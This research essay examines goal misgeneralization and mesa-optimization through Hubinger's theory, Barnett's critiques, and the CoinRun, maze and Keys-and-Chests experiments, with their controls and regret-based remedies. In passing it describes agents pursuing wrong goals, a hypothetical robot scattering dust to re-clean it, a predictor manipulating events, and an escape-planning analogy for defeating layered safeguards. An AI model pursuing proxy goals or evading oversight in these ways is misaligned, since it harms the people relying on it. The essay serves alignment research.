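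Barnett took a similar position in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, using his own keys and chests game. He imagined a feedforward network that always moves toward the nearest key. The network could rely on a crude rule, such as following a wall until a key comes into view and then heading for it, even though it would look to an observer as if it ranked its options by how many keys they bring. In his opinion, following such a rule hardly counts as optimizing.

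The example is persuasive for open or simple mazes, but wall-following is an awkward rule for the network the team later used. To follow a wall into a dead end and out again, an agent needs its current heading, which a network without memory can get only from the current picture. If such a network reliably solves large mazes, it probably uses more of the layout than Barnett's rule requires. It still isn't necessarily a planner, since it might have learned to recognize dead ends without comparing routes.

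Barnett also argued that people don't fit the 2019 definition. He suggested that when someone makes a decision, the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, produced mainly by heuristics. He saw little reason to think it then compares them against an explicit objective. Since people can be dangerous, he concluded that danger doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. Others in the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* replied that people do sometimes optimize explicitly, for example when trying to get out of debt.

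One commenter there illustrated the point with three prisoners. Alice spends every free moment planning her escape. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans to leave. Bob behaves like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on an escape for the other hour. Five layers of security that each work 90 percent of the time would hold Carol 99.999 percent of the time, but Alice or Bob could find a way to make all five fail together. The prison therefore has to treat Bob like Alice, even though he mostly behaves like Carol. The commenter concluded that one should ask whether explicit search for a wrong goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour, even if it doesn't explain all of it.

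This seems right, and it means the theory can assume less, since a mostly heuristic network could still be worrying if it sometimes searches. Shah agreed that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition, but pointed out that solutions often do. Researchers who expect a mesa-optimizer may try to find its objective in the network's parameters and check it, which would probably not work on a system like Bob.

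Barnett and Hubinger returned to this issue under *Malign Generalization without Internal Search*. Barnett thought that a tool built to find one well-defined objective would fail on agents like his lunar lander, particularly if their rules were deeply nested. Hubinger replied that a fixed set of rules for switching between objectives is easy enough to read. He worried more about an agent whose objective keeps changing in response to its own optimization, as people's objectives seem to do. So they disagreed partly about what researchers will be able to read inside a network, which experiments that record only behaviour can't settle.

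The games bear on the narrower question of whether a demonstration needs a network that searches. Langosco and colleagues observed competent pursuit of the wrong goal in networks that lacked one of the main features that, according to the theory, help a network search. If those networks ran no search, then Hubinger's requirement was too strong. But the team didn't test for search, and a single pass through many layers might contain a shallow version of it. Hubinger had already relaxed the requirement anyway. In a later comment, he recommended his maze example because it clearly explains how an agent can be capable without being aligned, even if it isn't obviously searching. Toy games provide little evidence about his other suspicion, that seriously dangerous capabilities would need optimization.

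### Two framings of the same failure

In a separate 2021 post on terminology, the team behind the games traced much of the confusion to two ways of dividing up the alignment problem, which they called the objective-focused approach and the generalization-focused approach.

The objective-focused approach comes from Hubinger and colleagues and divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. It is natural if advanced systems will plan flexibly toward goals they represent internally and researchers can learn to find those goals. It gives researchers something definite to look for inside the network. Mikulik defended part of this outlook in the discussion of Barnett's post. He thought that talking only about bad generalization would be too limiting, and he expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents are structured, probably one that involves goals.

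Its weak point is the behavioral objective. Inferring one requires an assumption about how well the system plans, a problem already raised in the discussion under *2-D Robustness*. Assuming perfect planning rules out capability failures by definition, but allowing for mistakes means deciding which actions are mistakes and which express an unusual preference. A powerful system might also use such a complicated mix of heuristics that no simple objective predicts what it does.

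The generalization-focused approach, which the team credited to Shah, starts from the behaviour developers need, which is strong performance in normal situations (the training distribution) and acceptable behaviour in all situations. A practical argument for it is that developers can only check how a model performs in the situations they give it. How the training objective would have scored any other situation does not affect the trained model. The approach also covers more cases, since it applies both to a planner with the wrong goal and to a bundle of heuristics that stays competent in new situations but works toward the wrong outcome.

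*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* supports this wider scope. It places strategies on a scale that runs down to plain lookup tables and proposes including all of them in the problem. Realistic strategies that don't search will still compress what they have learned, and a compressed rule can perform well in training but generalize in the wrong direction.

The drawback of this wider scope is that an account with no assumptions about what is inside a model gives researchers less to look for there. The boundary between capability failures and objective failures also remains fuzzy, and the team proposed treating them as ends of a spectrum. One reader asked whether the approach would count it as a failure of the training objective if a model hacked the computer it was training on and started doing catastrophic things over the internet. This case is harder because the approach relies on a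 clean division between behaviour in training and behaviour afterwards.

The generalization-focused approach seems better suited to experiments on small games, because an experimenter can observe competent behaviour in a changed level but can't yet observe an objective directly. Shah also strongly preferred this approach, but warned that this was not independent evidence, because the post's description of it drew on Shah's own talks and comments. Shah and colleagues later used the same approach to define goal misgeneralization.

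### What the experimenters said they had not shown

In the terminology post, the team chose "objective robustness" over "inner alignment" because many readers associated the latter with mesa-optimization. They wanted to avoid confusion over whether their work was the first empirical demonstration of mesa-optimization, and stated that it was not. Koch and colleagues describe misaligned learned optimizers as a noteworthy special case of the failure they study. They do not assume that an agent represents its behavioral objective explicitly, although it sometimes may.

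By 2022 the distinction between mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization had become sharper. Langosco and colleagues treat them as distinct behaviours, and on that basis say that they neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization. An agent can misgeneralize without running an internal optimization process, and a mesa-optimizer might have the correct objective but still cause trouble by pursuing it in an undesirable way. Their example is a prediction system that influences events to make its forecasts come true.

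Langosco and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, under a sufficiently broad definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization may be the same thing as misaligned mesa-optimization. They prefer a separate term because it emphasizes the link to other failures under distribution shift and doesn't depend on any particular notion of optimization.

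## Building games in which two goals earn the same reward

An agent that stays competent in new levels may still pursue the right goal there. Langosco and colleagues therefore name a second prerequisite for goal misgeneralization, a proxy that is correlated with the reward in training but diverges from it at test time. Even then, the failure may not occur, since the network and the training algorithm may bias the agent toward the rewarded goal. So the experimenter needs training levels in which two goals call for the same behaviour and test levels in which they don't, and must then observe which goal the agent follows.

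The team built four games on this plan. In the main experiments, the agents saw the changed levels only after training ended, and agents trained from different random starts behaved consistently.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Candidate goals | Behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere within reach | Get the coin, or move right | Runs to the right end and generally ignores the coin |
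| Maze I | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the cheese, or reach the corner | Goes to the corner |
| Maze II | A yellow line, anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line, anywhere | Reach a line, or reach something yellow | Chooses the yellow gem 89 percent of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests, or collect keys | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

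### When a level cannot separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later gave a precise condition for a level in which training can't discourage a proxy. Write R for the true reward function, R̃ for a function that rewards the proxy instead, and V for expected return, as before. The level ℓ is "non-distinguishing" if

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\ell)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\ell)$$

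The condition is that every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a level that meets this condition, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly already earns the highest possible reward, so training has nothing to correct. Some policies that are best for the true goal may do badly on the proxy, but this doesn't affect whether training would discourage the proxy.

In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the maximum possible reward by more than a chosen amount. The test needs such levels, but moving the reward doesn't always produce one. If the cheese lies on the only route to the top right corner, an agent heading for the corner will pick it up on the way, so its behaviour doesn't show whether its goal is the cheese or the corner.

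Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2022 games as having no distinguishing levels in training, which seems slightly too strong for Keys and Chests. When they rebuilt that game with 3 keys and 10 chests in each training level, they called the levels only "approximately" non-distinguishing. This is probably because an agent that pursues only keys has no reason to look for a chest after picking up the last key, so it may finish with unused keys and lose a little reward.

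The condition compares whole policies, so it can hold even when the two reward functions give reward at different times. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. A mesa-optimizer whose objective is button presses and one whose objective is lamp light will both press the button as often as they can, so they score the same. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the training data contain enough information to identify the right goal. But a process that selects networks by their output may still return one with the wrong goal.

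The games differ in how well their rewards distinguish the two goals. In Maze I, a reward for reaching the corner would arrive at the same step as the reward for reaching the cheese, so the data cannot separate the two goals. In CoinRun, a reward for moving right would arrive at almost every step, whereas the actual reward is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. Both goals still require nearly the same play. In Keys and Chests, the agent receives the reward for opening a chest, not for picking up a key, so the data favour chests.

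### The coin and the corner

In CoinRun's ordinary levels, the coin stands next to a wall at the far right, and touching it ends the episode. An agent that keeps moving right and survives will therefore touch the coin whether or not it has learned anything about coins. For the test, Langosco and colleagues generated new levels and put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident.

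Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agent. When the coin was in the middle of the level, this agent also ran to the end and typically ignored the coin, so the result doesn't depend on one team's training run.

In 2021, Koch and colleagues considered it clear that the agent had learned to reach the far right end of the level. In the 2022 text, the team was more cautious, writing only that the behaviour suggests a goal of moving right and that other goals could explain it, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left. The team needed only one plausible proxy to show goal misgeneralization, but needed a separate test to tell these proxies apart.

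Maze I looks similar but is harder to navigate. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the squares without loops, so there is exactly one route between any two of them. To reach the top right corner, an agent often has to move left or down first, and a wrong turn leads to a dead end. When the team returned the cheese to random positions, the agent ignored it and still found its way to the corner. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, since a confused agent would seldom reach one particular square in maze after maze.

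Koch and colleagues had grouped these two games under the label "action space proxies", meaning that the agent had replaced the reward with a simple pattern of actions. They suspected that training favors a policy such as "move as far right as possible" because it is simple to carry out. This explanation works well for CoinRun, where the same few actions are useful almost everywhere, but a reader of the 2021 results noticed that it fits the maze less well, because getting to the corner is much more complicated than always moving right.

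By 2022 the team had replaced the label with two more accurate ones. A directional proxy is a way of moving, such as going right in CoinRun, and a location proxy is a place, such as the corner in Maze I. The new labels separate moving in a direction, which a few rules could produce, from reaching a place, which requires the agent to find a route.

Both games still involve a conflict between how something looks and where it is. In training, the agent could have learned to recognize the coin or the cheese, but position predicted the reward just as well, and in both games the agent learned to rely on position.

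### Colour or shape

In Maze II, the team placed the rewarded object at random during training so that the agent would have to recognize it instead of relying on its position. The 2022 version uses a yellow diagonal line as this object. At test time the maze contains a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent can follow colour or shape but not both.

The agent sometimes got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues counted 102 tests in which it had a real choice, and it chose by colour in 89 percent of them. They left out mazes in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, because going to the red line there would not show a preference. An agent with no preference would have chosen each object about half the time, so 89 percent is far more than chance would explain.

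In 2021, Koch and colleagues used different objects. They trained the agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It went to the star, again following colour rather than shape. They wrote that the agent always chose the star unless it got stuck, but gave no count. The later version replaced "always" with a percentage, which makes the claim weaker but more useful. The preference for yellow appeared with both pairs of objects, which is modest evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular drawing.

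It's less clear that either version shows a failure. In CoinRun the coin is still present at test time, so the original reward determines what the agent should have done. Maze II rewarded reaching yellow lines, but there are none at test time, so the reward doesn't determine which of the two new objects is better. Langosco and colleagues accept this and call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines rather than gems. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later study of the game, sets the same condition.

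Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a game that avoids the problem. A mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which sits on a dish in ordinary training levels. The test levels separate the cheese from the dish. Both original objects are still there, so an agent that goes to the dish and leaves the cheese has clearly failed by the reward it trained on. Agents failed this way when levels that separated the two were rare enough in training.

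Maze II is better understood as a measurement of which goal an agent learns when two goals earn the same reward. This was one of the uses Hubinger had in mind when he proposed a survey of proxies. But the experiment gives only weak support to the claim that an agent can go wrong under a correct reward, because the experimenters decide after training which goal is wrong.

### More keys than chests

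In the other three games, the proxy matches the reward perfectly throughout training. Langosco and colleagues present Keys and Chests as a different type of example, because collecting keys is a good but imperfect proxy for opening chests.

At test time, the rules stay the same and only the numbers of keys and chests change. A level with k keys and 2k chests allows at most k openings, and so does a level with 2k keys and k chests. Swapping the two numbers therefore doesn't change how many chests a perfect agent can open, but the agent has to start looking for chests instead of keys.

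The trained agent didn't make this switch. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although only half the keys could ever be of use. Doing so doesn't reduce the total reward for the episode as long as the agent gets to the chests eventually, but it does reduce the discounted return that training maximizes. The team set the discount factor γ to 0.999, so a chest that the agent opens 100 steps later than necessary counts for about 10 percent less:

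$$0.999^{100}\approx 0.905$$

The game displays the agent's keys as a row of icons in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those icons and never got to the remaining chests. This is striking evidence that it responds to anything that looks like a key, since the icons can't be picked up and had never brought it any reward. But it could also be seen as a failure of capability. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent had probably seldom seen a full row of icons and may have mistaken them for part of the maze.

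The team's learning curves show much lower reward on the levels with many keys than on the training levels. A delay alone wouldn't lower the undiscounted total, so much of the shortfall probably came from chests the agent never opened.

The result falls somewhat short of Barnett's original standard, under which the agent should collect many keys while opening few or no chests. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reader thought that "collect all the keys, then open all the chests" might fit equally well. If so, the agent's fault is milder, because its goal includes opening chests and it has only learned an inefficient order.

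Hubinger and colleagues had given a reason to expect agents to value something like keys for their own sake. Training can build in a preference for things that usually lead to reward, so that the network doesn't have to work out what those things are each time it acts. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading genes would have to realize, in order to avoid stubbing a toe, that doing so slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain is much easier. Similarly, an agent that values keys doesn't have to reason about how a key here connects to a chest several corridors away. Langosco and colleagues add that proxies tend to be easier to learn when they occur more often than the reward itself.

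### Side-effect and instrumental alignment

The theory paper has its own terms for how a wrong goal can go with the reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues define them by causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that an increase in the first causes an increase in the second:

$$\text{side-effect: }\;O_{\text{mesa}}\rightarrow O_{\text{base}}\qquad\qquad\text{instrumental: }\;O_{\text{base}}\rightarrow O_{\text{mesa}}$$

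A mesa-optimizer is side-effect aligned if pursuing its own objective directly raises the base objective in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. Sweeping makes the floor clean, so the robot scores well. If the robot later gets the chance to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so, because it can then sweep the floor again.

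A mesa-optimizer is instrumentally aligned if raising the base objective directly raises its own objective, so it does what the designers want as a means to its own end. An example is a robot whose objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to get is on the floor, so the robot cleans well, but once it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

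Both are special cases of a more general pattern, in which some third quantity X raises the two objectives together:

$$O_{\text{mesa}}\leftarrow X\rightarrow O_{\text{base}}$$

If X is the mesa-objective itself, the result is side-effect alignment, and if X is the base objective, it is instrumental alignment.

Keys and Chests fits the side-effect definition because an agent that walks from key to key runs into chests on the way and opens them. Opening chests is not a means of collecting keys, since each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues nevertheless list the game under "instrumental goals", meaning that keys are a means to the reward. In the theory of learned optimization, "instrumental" means the reverse, that the reward is a means to what the agent wants. A reader who moves between the papers can easily mistake the game for an example of the theory's instrumental case.

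An instrumental version would need a different game. Suppose the agent earns its reward for opening chests, every chest releases a gem, and the agent learns to pursue gems. In training, it would open chests to get them. If the test levels had gems on the floor, the agent would collect those and leave the chests shut, much as the robot turns to the potted plant.

Shah had trouble with these terms as early as 2019, objecting that Hubinger's dustpan example of the instrumental case seemed to reverse cause and effect. To Shah, the example looked like an agent that has to do X in order to do Y and learns to value X, which is also the structure of Barnett's game. Shah would therefore have put the dustpan and the keys in the same category, although they belong to different categories under the definitions.

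The objection seems fair. Whether cleaning causes the dirt to move, or the reverse, depends on whether "cleaning" means the activity or its result. The general diagram fits better, with sweeping as the X that both cleans the room and fills the pan. The keys are less ambiguous, because picking up a key and opening a chest are separate events that always happen in the same order.

The remaining games can be sorted in the same way:

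- **CoinRun** is a side-effect case if the goal is to move right, since moving right carries the agent into the coin.
- **Maze I** could be called a side-effect case, because arriving in the corner brings the agent to the cheese. But a single event satisfies both goals, so the general diagram fits at least as well, with X as the walk to that square.
- **Maze II** fits only the general diagram. Being yellow and being a line are two properties of one object, and neither causes the other. Reaching the object satisfies both goals at once, as reaching a red door does in the theory paper's own maze.

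None of the four is an instrumental case. That agrees with Hubinger's forecast that side-effect cases would appear first, but it is a weak test because the team never built a game that could produce an instrumental case. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* had asked whether anyone could produce an instrumentally pseudo-aligned model and whether anyone could recreate the two cleaning robots in simple grid worlds, and these experiments left both questions open.

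The four games also cover only part of pseudo-alignment as the theory defines it. Hubinger and colleagues also describe approximate alignment, in which a network can represent the base objective only roughly, and suboptimality alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence might clean diligently because it believes the dirt it removes is destroyed, and stop when it learns otherwise. The 2019 list of experiments included searches for both, for instance by limiting a network's size or by offering it a simple strategy and a complicated one that lead to different results.

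Strictly speaking, all these terms presuppose a mesa-optimizer, so applying them to the games requires substituting the behavioral objective for the mesa-objective. This changes little in side-effect cases, because the causal link between keys and chests is part of the maze and exists however the agent chooses its moves. It matters more in instrumental cases, because saying that an agent opens chests as a means of getting gems is a claim about how it chooses its actions. An agent with a fixed habit of opening chests might behave the same way until the gems were moved.

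### Which game is hardest to dismiss

Hubinger's worry about trivial demonstrations applies most directly to CoinRun and the mazes. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the training rewards in those games leave the goal underspecified, so the agent will misgeneralize unless the training algorithm's biases happen to match what the designers intended.

The worry applies most to the two mazes, because the team made Maze I ambiguous on purpose and the reward in Maze II doesn't determine which outcome would be a mistake.

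Keys and Chests best answers the logical part of the objection. Its two goals yield reward at different moments and lead to slightly different scores, so the agent had evidence that the reward came from chests, yet it still overvalued keys. But the team chose the ratio of keys to chests so that collecting keys would lead to high reward, and the agent's failure is only partial. The experiment would be more persuasive if it had measured how often agents left easily reachable chests unopened.

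Of the four examples, CoinRun best answers the objection that they were built for the purpose, because its ambiguity was already in the benchmark. The agent is also clearly skilled, and the coin remains in the test levels, so readers can see what the agent should have done. But both goals earned the same reward in training, so CoinRun doesn't show that an agent will follow a proxy despite evidence against it.

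## Controls that tell one learned goal from another

An agent that runs past the coin might be indifferent to coins, mildly attracted to them, or unable to recognize one in an unfamiliar place. It might also be heading for the end wall rather than just moving right. Videos can't distinguish these possibilities, and Shah and colleagues describe the CoinRun clips on their website as cherry-picked, so experimenters have to count outcomes and change one thing at a time.

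Researchers first have to check that the agent still functions. In a talk on their work, Langosco and colleagues showed a capability failure for comparison, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's images. In their CoinRun counts, they recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin and reached the end. But they measured capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on the levels with moved coins. Their plot therefore doesn't show how often capability failures occurred on the levels that tested the agents' goals.

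### Hitting the coin by accident

CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent that has not learned to pursue coins will still bump into many of them. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would touch the coin if the coin were invisible to it. An agent that has not learned to pursue coins should miss them about as often as this policy does. The trained agent's rate of goal misgeneralization was lower than this policy's rate of missing the coin, even when the coin was at the far end of every training level.

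This doesn't quite fit the team's statement that the agent generally "ignores the coin completely". A nearby coin may attract the agent a little, or it may change the agent's movements without attracting it, for instance by making the agent jump as it would near an obstacle. Misplaced coins might also confuse the agent and get it killed more often. Because an agent that dies before reaching the end doesn't count as misgeneralizing, this would lower its misgeneralization rate even if it collected no more coins. The baseline can distinguish complete indifference to the coin from some kind of response, and the evidence favours a response, but it doesn't identify which kind.

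The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a cruder comparison. The team wrote an agent that picks at random among three rightward moves, one of them a jump, and it got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. An agent they trained in the usual way got it in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. The 3.63-point gap is too large to be chance over that many levels. The team thought it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it avoids monsters and lava better, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. The hand-written agent is much less skilled than the trained one, so the comparison can't separate skill from a slight interest in coins. The invisible-coin baseline is better here if it keeps the trained agent's skill, as its description suggests.

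A success rate needs a baseline. An agent that collects the coin in 59 percent of levels does only slightly better than one that moves right at random. Armstrong and colleagues also watched their agent play and found it jumping endlessly against the right wall with the coin in view behind it, which is hard to explain if the agent was pursuing the coin.

A more direct test came from a later online discussion of such experiments. The experimenter places the agent where it can pursue one possible goal only by taking a detour from another, and varies the length of the detour. If the agent gives up some rightward progress to fetch a coin, it must value coins to some extent. Neither CoinRun team reported a test like this.

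### Moving the reward during training

Another control changes the training levels. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at a random position in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels, and the 2022 version extended the range to 20 percent. Goal misgeneralization was already much rarer at 2 percent, which is only about 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000. One reader of the 2021 plot estimated the reduction at about a factor of three.

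The same kind of network learned to reach coins away from the wall once a few levels required it, so the failure can't be explained by an inability to recognize such coins or learn to reach them. The failure must come largely from the ordinary training levels, together with whatever makes training favour position over appearance. But the sweep can't show whether the original agent was moving right or heading for the wall, because either habit would lose reward in the levels with randomly placed coins.

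The same reader noticed that capability failures became more frequent as random coins became more common. He suggested that an agent trained with more random coins may learn that going right isn't enough before it becomes competent at anything more complicated. That seems plausible, but neither version of the paper tests it.

For Maze I, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear during training from the single corner square to a region of size 16. Agents trained with larger regions earned more reward in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the team was somewhat surprised that they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

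The result goes further than the original Maze I, where nothing in training distinguished the cheese from the corner. Here agents followed a proxy despite some evidence against it. But the evidence was fairly weak, because an agent could learn to head for the corner, pick up any cheese within a few squares of it, and lose little reward in training. The sweep also reports average reward, which doesn't distinguish an agent that went to the corner from one that got lost.

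### What the critic had learned

The actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic, which estimates the reward still to come, might each have learned a different goal.

In 2021 the team followed the critic's estimate through a single episode and saw it respond much more strongly to the approaching end wall than to the coin. For the 2022 paper they compared the critic's average estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had apparently learned to assign a high value to the coin's usual location.

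The team also made attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They cautioned that the maps alone couldn't rule out some role for the coin, and averages over many images could hide a small effect that occurs only when the coin is close.

The critic test helps to show whether the critic values the coin or the end of the level, but it does not test the actor. The actor could in principle pursue coins even if the critic's value estimates did not depend on them, or the reverse. This matters for the invisible-coin result, because the actor may respond slightly to the coin even though the critic shows no sign of doing so.

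### A wall the agent can walk through

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the agent kept moving right.

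This is evidence that "move right" describes the actor better than "go to the wall", and because it happened in all 114 cases, it is unlikely to be due to chance. It also shows that the actor and critic had learned different proxies. The team describes the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since the actor learns partly from the critic's estimates. They point out that such a mismatch could make an agent misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the right values.

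The mismatch is understandable because the actor and critic need different information. Moving right is the best action in most CoinRun situations, so the actor can do well without tracking the distance to the end. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will arrive, and a visible end wall is very useful for that.

The wall test doesn't rule out some explanations. In training, touching the coin by the wall ended the episode, so the agent never had to decide what to do after arriving. Walking on may reflect a habit of pressing right that nothing in training would have changed, rather than a preference for being further right. The test also can't distinguish moving right from seeking the far edge of whatever space is available. Each explanation gives "move right" a different meaning for the network's internal workings.

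### The published CoinRun model

Another control is to test an independently trained agent, in case the result comes from a quirk of one team's training. In the 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and others analysed an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun, and they published the model. Its critic appeared to assign value to the coin. Koch, Langosco and their collaborators ran this model on levels with moved coins and found that it behaved like their own, going to the end of the level and ignoring the coin unless it ran into it.

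They then applied the article's tools to the modified levels. The coin generally no longer received positive value. In ordinary levels, one of the features the tools identified in the network had clearly responded to coins. In the modified levels, several features responded to coins along with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive.

Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the tests of its internals:

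- The published model came from the original CoinRun, where grey squares in the image show the character's speed, but the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks them. The agent therefore faced two changes at once.
- The team used the modified levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effect on the critic. A coin feature might still have had some effect but have been too weak to make the selection. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels instead.
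- A weaker effect could mean that the network detected the coin less strongly, or that the critic made less use of what the network detected. He expected a mixture of the two.
- The tools illustrate each feature with its most extreme examples, so coins can dominate the pictures even if the feature gives them little weight.

These comments do little to weaken the behavioural check. If anything, the missing squares make the agent's continued skill more impressive, though they could also have affected its response to coins. But the comments undermine any claim that moving the coin caused the network to stop detecting it. In the 2022 paper, the team relied on the simpler comparison of the critic's estimates.

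### Colour, keys and missing controls

In Maze II, the agent's preference for the yellow gem over the red line seemed to show that it had learned colour instead of shape. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* tested this with over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the game, evaluated on more than 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the object through one colour channel, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, so an agent that looks for green, for example, would find a yellow gem but not a red line, even if it had no general preference for colour over shape.

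Retraining with only a different random seed could also change an agent's preference, with some outliers as rare as one in 500. Langosco and colleagues had reported consistent behaviour across ten seeds. Ten runs are enough to show that a result isn't a fluke, but they have only about a 2 percent chance of including an outlier that rare.

Keys and Chests has the weakest controls of the four original games. The team did not report Barnett's comparison with a hand-written key collector and chest opener, or a version in which the agent sees only part of the maze. Without these controls, it's hard to tell an agent that learned to pursue keys from one that learned to pursue chests but plans a poor route.

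Abdel Sadek and colleagues later computed the best possible return from opening chests on each level of their own version of the game, checking 21,600 orders in which to collect three keys and open three chests. This gives the missing score for Barnett's ideal chest opener, but not for his ideal key collector. They also measured how many keys the agent carried. Their test levels have only three chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is collecting some it can't use.

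### Choosing levels by regret

The random-coin sweep doubles as a remedy, but it requires the designer to know that position is the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a way to find the right training levels without that knowledge. Their method uses regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy actually gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\ell)-V^R(\pi;\ell)$$

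Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the true goal and the proxy call for different behavior in a share α of the levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops before the policy is optimal. If it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the one that pursues the proxy.

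Minimax regret training brings in an adversary that chooses the levels, and it looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the adversary's worst choice. If a policy ignores the cheese in 1 percent of levels, its average loss is at most 0.01. But the adversary can choose only those levels, and the loss may then approach 1. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore satisfies

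$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{test}})\;\le\;\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

for any mix of test levels Λ_test that the adversary could have chosen. The guarantee doesn't mention the proxy, so nobody has to identify it. It weakens when the agent can't see everything it needs, because some regret is then unavoidable.

### How well it worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes based on the 2022 games, using a similar network. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mix. One regret-based method stored and replayed levels with high estimated regret. A second, ACCEL, also made edited copies of the levels it replayed.

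| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10 percent | Every version succeeded at 1 percent, some at less |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1 percent | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10 percent | ACCEL did very well with exact regret, but worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

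The 2 percent figure therefore held for CoinRun but was not a general threshold. Even Maze I's closest counterpart needed about five times that share. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that the earlier team tried no share smaller than 2 percent, but the 2021 version of that team's paper lists 1 percent.) When the rare levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, ordinary training did badly regardless of the region's size.

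The team checked that low reward meant an agent had learned the wrong goal. Agents that failed on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones, and they scored highly when the team counted visits to the corner or the dish. This is better evidence than low reward alone, because an incapable agent would score badly on both goals. The team also tested agents in 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese lay. Agents trained with better methods succeeded at more positions, but some still failed at certain ones.

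Two further controls concern why the agents preferred the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the designers encoded the dish in six input channels and the cheese in only one, to bias the agent toward the dish. With one channel for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels, so the failure depends partly on how prominent the designers made the proxy. The second control, longer training, helped only a little. With 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually recovered after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

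### Where level selection breaks down

The guarantee assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels. The methods in use can replay or copy a level that distinguishes the proxy from the reward, but when the training mix contained no such levels, agents misgeneralized. ACCEL avoided this when the team allowed its edits to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. This solution requires someone to give the method edits that can separate the proxy from the reward.

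Estimating regret is even harder because the best possible return is usually unknown. The practical estimate was the highest return any version of the agent had achieved in a level, minus the agent's current average return there. If the agent has never succeeded in a level, the estimate is zero, no matter how much reward the level offers. This probably explains much of the trouble in Keys and Chests, where an agent seldom gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce.

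Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) address this weakness in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They argue that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, particularly in large environments, and propose a new one that identifies them better. They aim to improve generalization overall, so the better estimate doesn't by itself show that agents will learn the right goal.

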